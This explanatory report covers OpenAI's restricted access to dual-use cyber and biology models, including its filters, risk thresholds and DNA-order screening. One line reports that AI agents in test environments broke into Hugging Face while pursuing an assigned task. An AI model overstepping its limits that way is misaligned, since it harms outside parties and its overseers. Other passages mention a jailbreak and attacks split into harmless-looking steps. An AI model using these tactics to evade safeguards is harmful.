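# Rosalind Biodefense and Trusted Access for Cyber: how OpenAI restricts dual-use models to approved defenders

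## Why some AI models are released only to approved users

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, offers most of its AI models to anyone who signs up. In 2026, however, it released its most permissive models for computer security and biology only to people and organisations it had approved, because the abilities that help someone guard against an attack also help someone carry one out. OpenAI calls this arrangement trusted access.

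OpenAI has two main programmes for approved users. Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026 and later ran under the name Daybreak, gives approved people and organisations models or settings that help with security tasks the public versions block. Rosalind Biodefense, which began on 29 May 2026, sponsors approved developers who build tools against biological threats. They use GPT-Rosalind, a series of life-sciences models available only to approved organisations.

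### Dual-use requests

An ability is dual-use when it serves both protection and attack, so the same request can come from a defender or an attacker. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who types "find vulnerabilities in my code", where vulnerabilities are flaws that an intruder could use. The user may be a programmer who wants to repair the flaws before anyone else notices them, or someone who has obtained the code and wants to break in. Finding the flaws takes the same work in both cases. The next step is often the same too, because a defender may also want an exploit, a working method of using a flaw to break in, to prove that the flaw is real and to decide which repair comes first.

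An equally ordinary request comes from a biologist who follows a protocol, the written recipe for an experiment, and gets no result. The biologist describes the steps and the outcome to a model and asks what went wrong. OpenAI tests its models on questions of this kind. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, describes a test in which scientists with doctorates wrote out protocols from their own laboratory work, added a realistic mistake such as a poor way of homogenising a sample, and asked for the fix. OpenAI suspects that hands-on skill, particularly in troubleshooting, is one of the main things that a novice who wants a biological weapon lacks. A model that can debug a protocol for a vaccine laboratory can also do it for that novice.

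### Trained refusals and filters

Models that anyone can use have two main layers of protection against misuse. The first is trained refusal, which means that OpenAI teaches the model during training to decline harmful requests. A model can also be trained to answer some requests in part. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, to help fully with low-risk security questions and to refuse requests for help with things like stealing passwords. For risky requests between these two, it trained the model to give the most useful answer it could while leaving out the dangerous part, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

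The other layer is a filter, a separate automated system that screens requests and answers and can block them in real time. OpenAI's filter works in two stages. A fast classifier checks only whether a conversation touches on a sensitive field. If it does, a slower reasoning model classifies the content using a written list of threat types and blocks whatever isn't allowed. OpenAI first built this design for biology and then copied it for cybersecurity. Some newer models also have a detector that monitors the model's internal activity as it writes and holds back the text while a second check runs.

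Both layers also block honest experts, because they assess only the words and not the user's purpose, and because OpenAI sets the filter to err towards blocking. On a set of hard test cases for GPT-5.3-Codex, the reasoning stage flagged 88.8% of the answers it should have, but only 24.1% of the answers it flagged belonged to the risky categories, so about three in four flags were false alarms. OpenAI built the set from borderline cases and past failures, so this ratio does not apply to ordinary traffic, although borderline requests are a large part of what security professionals send.

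The safeguards can also fail to stop attackers. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, needed about ten hours to find a jailbreak for GPT-5.3-Codex, a single message that got around the model's safeguards. Within 200 tries per request, it worked on about 78% of the forbidden security requests that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI therefore faces a tradeoff, because stricter safeguards stop more attackers but also restrict more legitimate experts.

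By September 2026 OpenAI had made its restrictions on public use much stricter. GPT-6 Astra's filter blocks public users from running large-scale automated searches for flaws and from chaining several exploits into one attack. It also blocks help with risky laboratory work, such as troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus, which is routine for some vaccine researchers. Two days before the release, OpenAI conceded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it expected more friction than it ultimately wanted, and that the checks might interrupt even work with no obvious link to security. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that the filter would also block some legitimate repair work by government agencies and businesses.

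### The Preparedness Framework

How strict OpenAI has to be depends on a policy of its own, which it first published in December 2023. The version of April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), deals only with severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It has two levels. In OpenAI's short gloss, a High capability could amplify existing routes to such harm, while a Critical one could open routes without precedent. The exact tests differ by field. (A zero-day is a flaw that the makers of the software do not yet know about, and a hardened system is one with strong defences.)

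| | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| **High** | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in making a known biological or chemical threat | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice |
| **Critical** | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, once connected to laboratory equipment, makes a regulated or new biological threat with no human involved | With no human involved, finds zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems and builds working exploits for them, or plans and carries out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from a broad goal alone |
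| **What High obliges OpenAI to do** | Secure the model against theft and misuse during development; have strong safeguards against malicious users before outside release | The same, and also have safeguards against the model acting harmfully on its own before large-scale use inside the company |
| **What Critical obliges OpenAI to do** | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that are good enough for this level | The same |

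OpenAI rates its own models. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

To address the risk from malicious users, OpenAI must be able to make at least one of three claims about every plausible route to severe harm: users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model, monitoring will catch them in time, or the people who have access will not use it that way. OpenAI calls the third option "trust-based access" and says identity checks and established customer relationships can help support it. OpenAI had accepted restricted release as a safeguard in writing about ten months before Trusted Access for Cyber began. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also lists access control as a separate kind of protection, alongside training a model to behave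 and detecting misuse.

Biology was the first area in which OpenAI's models reached High. In June 2025 OpenAI warned that they were getting close, and in July it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks by itself, as its first product with the High safeguards for biology. In December it gave a similar warning about cybersecurity. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI was planning as though every new model might reach High, after scores on one hacking exercise rose from 27% to 76% in three months.

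On 5 February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High capability in cybersecurity. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" in a post that Fortune (2026) quoted. The company was more careful, saying it had no definitive proof that the model was that capable but could not rule it out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. GPT-5.4 Thinking followed on 5 March. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) identifies it as the first general-purpose model with High safeguards for cybersecurity.

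Cybersecurity then passed biology as the higher-rated risk. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating in cybersecurity for Astra, a model still in development. On 1 September it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, and on 3 September it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. Astra's biology rating stayed at High.

No OpenAI model had triggered the duty to halt before, and it is unclear how fully the company complied. The 2025 policy gives examples of safeguards only for High and sets no standard for Critical. OpenAI said it expected to update the policy before any model reached Critical. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced a pause in the Astra work that did not meet new security rules and let the rest continue. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical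 capabilities* (2026), it said the policy needed to change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite in progress.

OpenAI first specified what safeguards at this level must achieve in *Path to Astra*. They must stop malicious users from building exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or carrying out complete attacks on hardened targets, and quickly contain any harmful action the model takes unprompted. In the same document, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. The standard became public two days before the model did.

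### The argument for restricted release

OpenAI reasons that if a defender and an attacker can send the same request, the wording alone can't distinguish them. Context helps somewhat, because a long conversation reveals more than a single question, and OpenAI has expanded the information its monitors use for accounts it considers high-risk. But attackers also control the context. They can claim to be testers, or divide an attack into small steps that each look harmless. OpenAI named this second tactic as a remaining risk of GPT-5.3-Codex and called it under-studied.

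A rule based only on the request must therefore help both people or block both. Helping both carried little risk while models were weak. As late as April 2025, OpenAI believed that even its best models, without safeguards, could not yet pose a severe risk in biology or security. That is no longer true of models at High capability or above. Blocking both also does harm, because it leaves security flaws and failed experiments unfixed.

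OpenAI also wants cyber defenders to be equipped from the outset because it expects many capable models to become widely available soon, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Withholding such tools from defenders achieves very little if attackers will soon have equivalents anyway, but keeping the strongest capabilities from everyone looks much more attractive if that will take a long time.

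In biology, OpenAI puts more weight on delaying attackers. It assumes that someone trying to make a weapon would need tailored help repeatedly, over many steps, so refusals, blocks and bans would wear the person down even if one answer slipped through. That is a decent reason to keep the public filters strict, but those filters can also block vaccine researchers. The need for another way to distinguish legitimate users from attackers is therefore at least as great as in cybersecurity.

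OpenAI proposes verifying a user's name and employer instead of guessing the purpose of each request. This helps in two ways. First, a member of a hospital's security team is more likely to be doing defensive work than an anonymous user is. Second, verification makes users accountable, because OpenAI can trace misuse to a person, cut off their access and make it harder for them to return under another name.

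OpenAI acknowledges that vetting users is only a partial safeguard. In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, it accepted that a bad actor might pass its vetting, the firm checking identities might make mistakes, and banned users might come back. Its planning for Astra also considers stolen accounts and approved users who go beyond their approved work. Approved users face fewer blocks, so one mistaken approval can help a bad actor far more than one mistaken answer.

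If a user's identity helps in deciding what to allow, one account can get a full answer to a request that is blocked for another. Trusted Access for Cyber and Trusted Access for Biology Research, its counterpart for using OpenAI's general models in biology, still monitor approved users and rule out the most dangerous kinds of help. Security users who keep asking for plainly harmful actions can lose their access.

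## How restricted release became OpenAI's repeated practice

OpenAI planned special access for biologists before it offered any to security professionals. The *GPT-5 System Card* (7 August 2025) describes a Life Science Research Special Access Program for vetted customers in fields such as biodefense. These customers would get a less restricted version of GPT-5's reasoning model, which handles harder problems. OpenAI had trained the public version never to give detailed, usable help on dual-use biology. The less restricted version would give that help but still block anything OpenAI classed as weaponisation, such as advice on evading the checks that companies run on DNA orders. OpenAI would consider each customer's biosafety, security controls and intended use before granting access.

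It is less clear whether anyone was admitted. OpenAI wrote that it was "building" the programme, and it counted the security of future participants among GPT-5's remaining risks. OpenAI's help page, *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, limits the programme to select institutions with existing service agreements, which must ask their account representative for an application. In July 2026 the page still used the word "building". Neither document names a participant. Biology therefore had a written policy for restricted access six months before cybersecurity had a working programme, but there is no good evidence that biologists were using it in that time. GPT-Rosalind did not arrive until 16 April 2026.

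### The February pilot

OpenAI made a similar promise to security professionals in December 2025. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), it said it would "soon" offer defenders tiered access to stronger capabilities, but it had not decided which to open to everyone and which to reserve. It also warned against relying on vetting alone, because cybersecurity touches almost every field.

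OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber eight weeks later, on 5 February 2026, as an exemption from the precautionary High safeguards it announced the same day with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI warned that those safeguards might affect developers and security professionals while it was still adjusting them.

The pilot did not have its own model. Individuals who verified their identity faced fewer blocks on sensitive security tasks. Researchers and teams that needed a more permissive model could express interest in an invitation-only programme, which OpenAI ran with a limited set of organisations. Approved users still had to follow OpenAI's usage policies, and OpenAI aimed to keep blocking data theft, malware and unauthorised testing. Some people who follow the field closely missed the launch, including Willison (2026), an independent software developer who writes about AI, as he admitted in April.

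### Models trained to refuse less

On 14 April OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, the first model it had trained specifically for defenders. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the model refuses legitimate security work less often than GPT-5.4. It can also analyse compiled programs, so defenders can look for malware or flaws without the source code. OpenAI first gave it to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. It was also expanding Trusted Access for Cyber to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but most of them got general models with fewer blocks. Those willing to give more proof that they were defenders could apply for a higher tier.

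OpenAI presented the release of GPT-5.4-Cyber as preparation for more capable models in the following months, but Willison called it OpenAI's answer to Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model. SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026) noted that Anthropic had unveiled Mythos one week earlier.

Two days after the release, in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), OpenAI named 17 organisations that had signed up, including banks such as JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs and security firms such as CrowdStrike. OpenAI also gave the model to government testing bodies in the United States and Britain to evaluate its abilities and safeguards.

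Later that spring OpenAI published a cybersecurity action plan with five pillars, the first of which was "democratizing cyber defense". OpenAI called the policy "controlled acceleration". According to the trade publication TechInformed, this means OpenAI rejects both unrestricted release and keeping the strongest models for a few chosen organisations. The company intended to reach smaller infrastructure providers through intermediaries, such as the firms that run their security. This goal is more ambitious than the February pilot's, and it makes vetting harder because OpenAI has less direct knowledge of who is using the models.

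OpenAI still released its next model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to a narrower group. On 7 May, about two weeks after releasing GPT-5.5, it began a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out three levels of access. Ordinary users had GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Approved defenders had the same model with fewer blocks, and OpenAI recommended this level for most security work. GPT-5.5-Cyber was for work that still ran into refusals, such as penetration testing, in which a system's owner authorises someone to try to break into it.

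OpenAI trained the preview mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5 and did not intend it to be much more capable. It wanted to learn from a small group of partners before going further. Daybreak dates from the same month, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*. It grouped OpenAI's security models, Trusted Access for Cyber, and Codex Security, which scans code for flaws and proposes repairs.

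OpenAI released the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber on 22 June, this time trained to be more capable as well as more permissive. In *Daybreak* (2026), the company gave a new reason for the expansion, saying that AI had made flaws so easy to find that defenders now had more than they could fix. OpenAI therefore wanted its models to help with testing and repairs too. It still limited the model's release to trusted defenders.

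On the same day, OpenAI launched the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program with a first group of security and consulting firms, including Cisco, IBM and Palo Alto Networks. The partners may build GPT-5.5 into the products and services they sell, with fewer requests blocked under Trusted Access for Cyber. Their customers benefit from the model's work, but only the partners can use the model directly, so OpenAI could reach many organisations without approving each one. In the previous month, it had also made access agreements with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and institutions of the European Union.

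### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

On 10 August OpenAI reorganised cyber access into the two tiers it still uses. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) recommends Daybreak Blue for most defenders. Blue gives them general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's main model that summer, without the separate filters that screen security requests, but the models keep their trained refusals. Daybreak Red gives access to models OpenAI has trained for security work, and its users include people who look for new flaws, build exploits or test systems by attacking them. Both tiers are open to approved individuals as well as organisations.

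The new model in Red was GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI had trained it partly to find unknown flaws and combine exploits, and partly to refuse less. OpenAI openly linked the second aim to security researchers' complaints that GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing requests. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.5-Cyber still failed to complete more than four in ten of the advanced requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that defenders faced high refusal rates from the leading companies' models.

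The release of GPT-5.6-Cyber also came three days after OpenAI announced that Astra might have reached Critical. OpenAI rated the new model High, which is below Critical, but it expected fully autonomous attacks to spread and said the time left to prepare for them was shrinking.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra, on 5 November. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to unveil GPT-6 Cyber model* that some Red customers had been testing it since at least September. It was the first cyber model that OpenAI rated Critical, and the company introduced it in *GPT‑6 Cyber* as a model trained to stay "within the scope that researchers set". OpenAI emphasized scope because of an accident in July, when AI agents in its test environments broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while pursuing an assigned task. In *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, Riley (2026) describes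 a safety test that OpenAI based on the incident. The model gets a hard task surrounded by easy targets that it must leave alone.

OpenAI first released GPT-6 Cyber to a select group of Red customers and planned to add the rest over the following weeks. By default, requests that customers' own software sent to the model through the API had to come from approved networks. On the day of the GPT-6 Cyber release, OpenAI also began opening GPT-5.6-Cyber to all Red customers, set up a separate Red group for defenders of critical infrastructure, and extended early access to Astra through Blue to more organisations and individual researchers. Access to each model tends to widen over time, while the next model starts again with a small group.

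### Credits and subsidies

Organisations approved to use a model still need to be able to pay for it. When OpenAI launched the February pilot, it also committed $10 million in API credits through its Cybersecurity Grant Program, which it had run since 2023. It wanted teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software or critical infrastructure. The first recipients were Socket and Semgrep, which work on the security of software components, and the research firms Calif and Trail of Bits. All four already had expertise, so the grants mostly helped capable defenders do more.

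In September, on the day it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced a $1 billion commitment to defenders with limited resources, a hundred times larger than its earlier commitment (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). OpenAI wants them to use the $1 billion within six months. It began with the United States and gave priority to water systems, electricity grid operators, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and people who maintain open-source software. By then, Daybreak had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces.

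A small water utility would gain little from access to a model if nobody there knew how to use it. OpenAI therefore included training and technical support, which it first piloted with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a group that circulates warnings about attacks among American public bodies. OpenAI had recently offered similar help to states and utilities affected by attacks on US water systems, including access, technical help, and up to $1 million in free credits.

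OpenAI describes the $1 billion in one place as covering access, training, support and partnerships, and in another as subsidised access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak* calls it credit against OpenAI's own products. It is not a cash grant, so its value depends on OpenAI's prices and on how much of the credit defenders use. The six-month period is also a target.

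The following week OpenAI said it would approve every verified government entity for Daybreak Blue, at half the standard commercial price. Governments can also request Red, but without a discount. The pricing fits a policy of distributing the less risky tier widely and leaving the specialised models to customers who particularly need them.

### Why OpenAI kept using the method

Capability thresholds explain well how OpenAI's use of restricted release began. OpenAI was already planning special access for biologists when it released ChatGPT agent, its first product with High safeguards in biology. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber on the same day as its first model with High safeguards in cybersecurity. The December promise came earlier, but OpenAI made it because it expected to need those safeguards soon.

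The fit is much worse after February. OpenAI derived every cyber model from a general model it had released some weeks earlier, and the general model had a new rating in only one of these cases.

| General model | Public release in 2026 | OpenAI's cyber rating | Restricted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February | High, as a precaution | None; approved users met fewer blocks on the same model |
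| GPT-5.4 | 5 March | High | GPT-5.4-Cyber, 14 April |
| GPT-5.5 | Late April | High | GPT-5.5-Cyber, preview 7 May and full version 22 June |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | High | GPT-5.6-Cyber, 10 August |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Critical | GPT-6 Cyber, 5 November |

The May preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber is the hardest release to explain by a capability threshold. OpenAI did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, which the public could use, so a rule based only on capability would have treated the two models alike. OpenAI had said in April that its safeguards were good enough for a broad release of current models, but that models trained to be more permissive needed tighter control. It restricted the cyber models largely because it had trained them to refuse fewer requests.

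Complaints about the restrictions appear to explain why OpenAI did so. In February, it acknowledged that restrictions caused friction for legitimate work. In May, it offered GPT-5.5-Cyber for tasks its models still refused, and in August it cited researchers' feedback as a reason to go further. The evidence for this explanation is decent, though much of it comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in presenting its products as what defenders want. Axios also reported the same problem across several companies.

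Complaints about refusals still don't fully explain OpenAI's approach. OpenAI could have reduced refusals without making its models better at attacking software, but from June it did both. The full GPT-5.5-Cyber, GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber all had extra training in security skills, which OpenAI would not have needed if it only wanted to stop blocking experts. The training would make sense if OpenAI also wanted to equip defenders before attackers caught up, or to sell a better security product.

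The commercial explanation is weak for the February launch of Trusted Access for Cyber but stronger for later decisions. Anthropic's Mythos cannot have prompted the programme, which OpenAI had started two months earlier. Mythos may have influenced the release date of GPT-5.4-Cyber, which came a week later, although that is little time to train a model and arrange its release. In June the partner programme brought OpenAI's models into other companies' security products, and Constellation Research's *OpenAI expands Daybreak program, updates GPT-5.5-Cyber, lands partners* described the changes in cybersecurity as a possible "big opportunity" for OpenAI.

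By autumn OpenAI was clearly trying to sell security products to businesses. In August it had hired Dali Rajic, who had a background in security software, as chief revenue officer, and Forlini reported that Rajic was leading those sales. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, cited a September forecast by the research firm Gartner that worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity would nearly double in 2026, to $51.3 billion. The subsidies could also increase sales, since a utility that builds its defences around Daybreak may keep paying after the credit runs out. They also fit OpenAI's stated aim of protecting essential services, and the dates aren't enough to distinguish the two motives.

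The causes probably followed one another. Because its models had reached High capability, OpenAI filtered security requests, and the filters blocked experts. Each new general model then had its own filters, so experts needed another version exempt from them. Commercial demand gave OpenAI a further reason to make those versions quickly and offer them to more customers.

The same sequence ran much more slowly in biology. OpenAI reached High there in July 2025 and conceded on its help page that its safeguards could cause "high friction" for some researchers. Yet GPT-Rosalind took another nine months to appear, whereas cybersecurity went from a promise to a pilot in eight weeks. Weaker commercial demand might explain the delay, as might the "conservative approach" that OpenAI says it takes to dual-use work in the life sciences.

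## What Rosalind Biodefense offers and to whom

OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind on 16 April 2026 as a tool for drug research, six weeks before it announced a biodefense programme. The model covers biology, drug discovery and translational medicine, the work of turning laboratory findings into treatments. OpenAI named it after Rosalind Franklin, whose research helped reveal the structure of DNA. A new drug takes roughly 10 to 15 years to get from the choice of a biological target to US approval. OpenAI argued in *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) that better choices at the start would benefit the whole process.

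A researcher might use GPT-Rosalind to review what scientists know about a disease, work out what a stretch of DNA does, or plan the next experiment. The model can consult databases and run specialist software. It began as a research preview for qualified US customers on OpenAI's Enterprise plan. Early customers included the drug makers Amgen and Moderna, the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific, and the Allen Institute, which does basic research.

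OpenAI restricted only the model, GPT-Rosalind. On the same day, it released a free plugin for Codex, its tool for coding and other long tasks. The plugin connects a model to more than 50 scientific databases and tools, and anyone can use it with OpenAI's general models. In April, a small biosecurity group without an Enterprise contract could therefore use the plugin to reach public data, but it had no obvious way to get GPT-Rosalind.

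### Two offers on 29 May

On 29 May OpenAI made two separate offers in one post, *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. It offered developers sponsorship under the name Rosalind Biodefense, and it offered wider access to GPT-Rosalind to selected US government and allied teams with approved missions in public health or biodefense. Press reports often merge the two offers. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*, for example, describes a single programme for developers and government partners, but Buntz (2026) distinguishes them in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*.

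Developers get free access to GPT-Rosalind through the API, which lets their own software send requests to the model, and help launching what they build. OpenAI's application page, *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, invites academic, nonprofit and government-affiliated teams, as well as small and medium-sized companies, from anywhere in the world. Applicants may already have a tool that the model could improve or be starting a new one.

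Eligible work includes modelling how a disease spreads, detecting outbreaks early, developing medical countermeasures, and improving non-pharmaceutical interventions (measures that slow a disease without drugs, such as cleaner air and better masks). OpenAI is most interested in projects where the model could noticeably improve the speed, quality or scale of defensive research. Some of the tasks it lists are fairly routine, such as combining data that different groups recorded in different formats.

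Government teams get GPT-Rosalind for their own scientists, who might use it to plan a response to an outbreak or develop a diagnostic test. OpenAI did not promise to pay for this use. According to Buntz, OpenAI had also briefed the White House and several federal agencies and was preparing to bring in public health agencies.

A government laboratory can benefit as soon as its staff use the model well, but a developer's tool helps only once other organisations adopt it. The tool could then reach far more people than OpenAI could approve one by one.

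OpenAI has since blurred the division. On 4 June it published *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), a five-part action plan whose first part is trusted access. The plan describes a separate route for governments, Government Trusted Access, and calls Rosalind Biodefense "one early pathway" within a larger agenda. But it also describes Rosalind Biodefense as a way for trusted institutions generally to use GPT-Rosalind and later models, which goes well beyond sponsoring developers.

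### The first participants

Fourth Eon Biosecurity was among the first developers OpenAI sponsored. It builds systems that check synthetic DNA orders so that laboratories and suppliers can stop dangerous ones. The Decoder reports that SecureDNA, which runs a free screening system, is using GPT-Rosalind for the same purpose.

OpenAI presented three other participants under its offer to governments, although only one, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, is a government laboratory. Livermore, which belongs to the US Department of Energy, designs possible medical countermeasures with supercomputer simulations and then tests them in the laboratory. Shankar Sundaram, who directs its Bioresilience Incubator, said his programme was examining whether AI could help scientists interpret complex data, choose stronger candidates and connect the simulations more efficiently with the experiments. Buntz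 lists Livermore, along with the Los Alamos and Sandia national laboratories, among the places where OpenAI already had deployments.

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, a university laboratory that does research for the US government, intends to build GPT-Rosalind into a platform for engineering proteins. The platform screens mutant enzymes, which are altered versions of the proteins that drive chemical reactions in living things. The laboratory wants to find variants that could serve as treatments or countermeasures, and to characterise emerging biological threats. The second purpose is dual-use because understanding what makes a threat dangerous also brings someone closer to knowing how to make it worse.

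The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) is an international body that funds vaccine development. Its 100 Days Mission aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. CEPI had the most urgent use for the model because on 17 May the World Health Organization had declared an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda a public health emergency, and the strain involved, Bundibugyo, had no licensed vaccine. Buntz wrote that CEPI was applying GPT-Rosalind to its mission, including against this outbreak. OpenAI wrote only that it was extending access to CEPI and that the mission covered the outbreak.

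These were mostly plans. Fourth Eon was "excited to test" the model, Livermore was examining its uses and the Johns Hopkins laboratory intended to integrate it. The list is decent evidence of interest from serious institutions, but it does not show that GPT-Rosalind had improved anyone's defences by the end of May.

### How DNA-order screening works

DNA screening is the easiest of these uses to follow because it ends in a simple decision about whether to fill an order. Companies that make synthetic DNA receive a sequence, written in the letters A, C, G and T, and send back the physical molecule. Most customers want it for ordinary research, but someone who can't get a sample of a dangerous virus might try to order its genetic material instead. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* argues that securing this step would block a key path from AI models' biological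 knowledge to a catastrophe.

The supplier checks the requested sequence and the customer's identity. Screening software first compares the sequence with a database of controlled ones, such as genes from dangerous viruses. SecureDNA's system does this automatically for orders of 30 letters or more. It is also designed to protect the customer's privacy, because an order can reveal a company's unpublished work. If nothing in the order looks dangerous and the customer seems legitimate, the supplier can make the DNA.

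A match requires more judgement. A fragment of a dangerous virus might be harmless by itself, and a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to want it. The supplier has to consider what the sequence could do and who is asking for it, then decide whether to fill the order, ask for more information or refuse.

Checking orders against a database has serious weaknesses. Scientists keep finding new threats, so the database goes out of date unless someone maintains it. A customer can also order pieces of a dangerous sequence from several suppliers and join them afterwards, so no single supplier sees the whole sequence. And AI tools can now help design proteins that do the same job as a known toxin but have a different sequence, which a search for close matches could miss. Transformer reports that only 3% of these design tools had any safety measures in 2025. It also reports that RAND, a research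 institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, classed 13 tools as high-risk. Eight of the 13 were open-source, so safeguards added later would not reach copies that people already have.

Fourth Eon is trying to solve the problem of unfamiliar designs with function-based screening, which judges a sequence by what it would probably do in a living thing, even if it looks unlike anything in a database. Gary Abel, co-founder and chief scientist, said Fourth Eon would test GPT-Rosalind in systems that "analyze sequences and generate detailed threat assessments". The model would therefore probably be most useful after a first automated check, on orders whose purpose is hard to judge. It could gather what scientists know about similar proteins and explain why a sequence is or isn't worrying.

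Whether this works depends on how often the system misses dangerous designs, which gives suppliers false confidence, and how often it flags harmless orders, which slows research and takes up reviewers' time. OpenAI announced the partnership when the test had barely begun and gave no error rates. Those rates would show whether GPT-Rosalind improves on existing screening.

Better software also does nothing about suppliers that don't screen. The Institute for Progress' *How to secure the DNA supply chain* proposes that more than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA, or desktop machines for making it, should screen both orders and customers, and treats mandatory screening as the most important first step. Altman and David Baker, a 2024 Nobel laureate in chemistry, were among the signers of a public letter asking Congress to require screening. Without such a rule, a malicious customer can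 look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

It is also unclear how a developer could distribute a tool that relies on GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI's general rules, in *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, allow approved organisations to use the API only for internal research tools, not for products for outside customers, and include no exception for Rosalind Biodefense. Yet on the programme's application page, OpenAI asks for projects that teams intend to license or distribute for the greatest public benefit. A developer could probably satisfy both by using the model to build and test a screening tool that runs without it. A tool that uses GPT-Rosalind to check each suspicious order would seem to need special permission.

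OpenAI settled this question for cybersecurity in June, when it let its Daybreak partners build GPT-5.5 into the products they sell. Biology would benefit at least as much from a similar arrangement, because a few screening systems could serve many DNA suppliers.

### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI did not announce a total budget, number of places or end date for Rosalind Biodefense, and it set no measures of success. Applicants must instead describe what success would look like for their own project, estimate a budget and explain what they could achieve at different levels of funding. The last request is slightly odd, because the page offers free use of the model and never mentions cash.

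OpenAI reviews applications as they arrive. Rejected teams get no detailed feedback but can submit a revised proposal. OpenAI expects accepted teams to share their findings early, and gives priority to applicants with a clear plan for making their work available to others. This could eventually produce good public evidence about the programme, but the programme as a whole will still be hard to judge if each team chooses its own test and outsiders don't know how much OpenAI spent or how many teams took part.

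The cyber programmes are easier to assess in this respect because OpenAI published the size of its credit commitments and the number of approved organisations. These figures measure effort more than benefit, but outsiders can compare them with the results.

In its June action plan, OpenAI defines success as stronger institutions, faster scientific response, better countermeasures and earlier warnings, and accepts that people should judge its work by those outcomes. The goals are sensible, but they have no numbers or dates. OpenAI does commit to running trials with experts, measuring effects in real use and publishing general findings where that would not spread dangerous information. It also suggests testing AI-supported plans in preparedness exercises, with clear measures of whether readiness improves. This is one of the more practical proposals in the plan, because a public health agency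 could run such an exercise long before the next pandemic.

OpenAI concedes in the same document that progress in biology depends on laboratories, materials, manufacturing and functioning health systems, none of which free use of a model supplies. Some of these were under pressure in the United States, where President Trump's April budget request proposed cutting $356 million from the federal office for preparedness and response and ending a programme that helps hospitals prepare for emergencies. According to Buntz, the request spared work on medical countermeasures. GPT-Rosalind seems most likely to help government scientists with that work.

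### From research preview to paid product

Within days of the May announcement, OpenAI opened the GPT-Rosalind series to eligible organisations worldwide, ending a restriction to US customers that had lasted about seven weeks (*Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*). The Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk was one of the organisations that benefited. OpenAI also began offering qualified organisations without an Enterprise account a workspace that it manages, which removed an obstacle for smaller groups. On 3 June it published the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) for a new version of the model, made by further training GPT-5.5.

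On 11 September OpenAI ended the research preview and made GPT-Rosalind generally available to eligible organisations, with published prices from 5 October. Customers still need OpenAI's approval, and a subscription alone doesn't give them the model. The published prices let developers estimate what the free API use in Rosalind Biodefense would otherwise cost.

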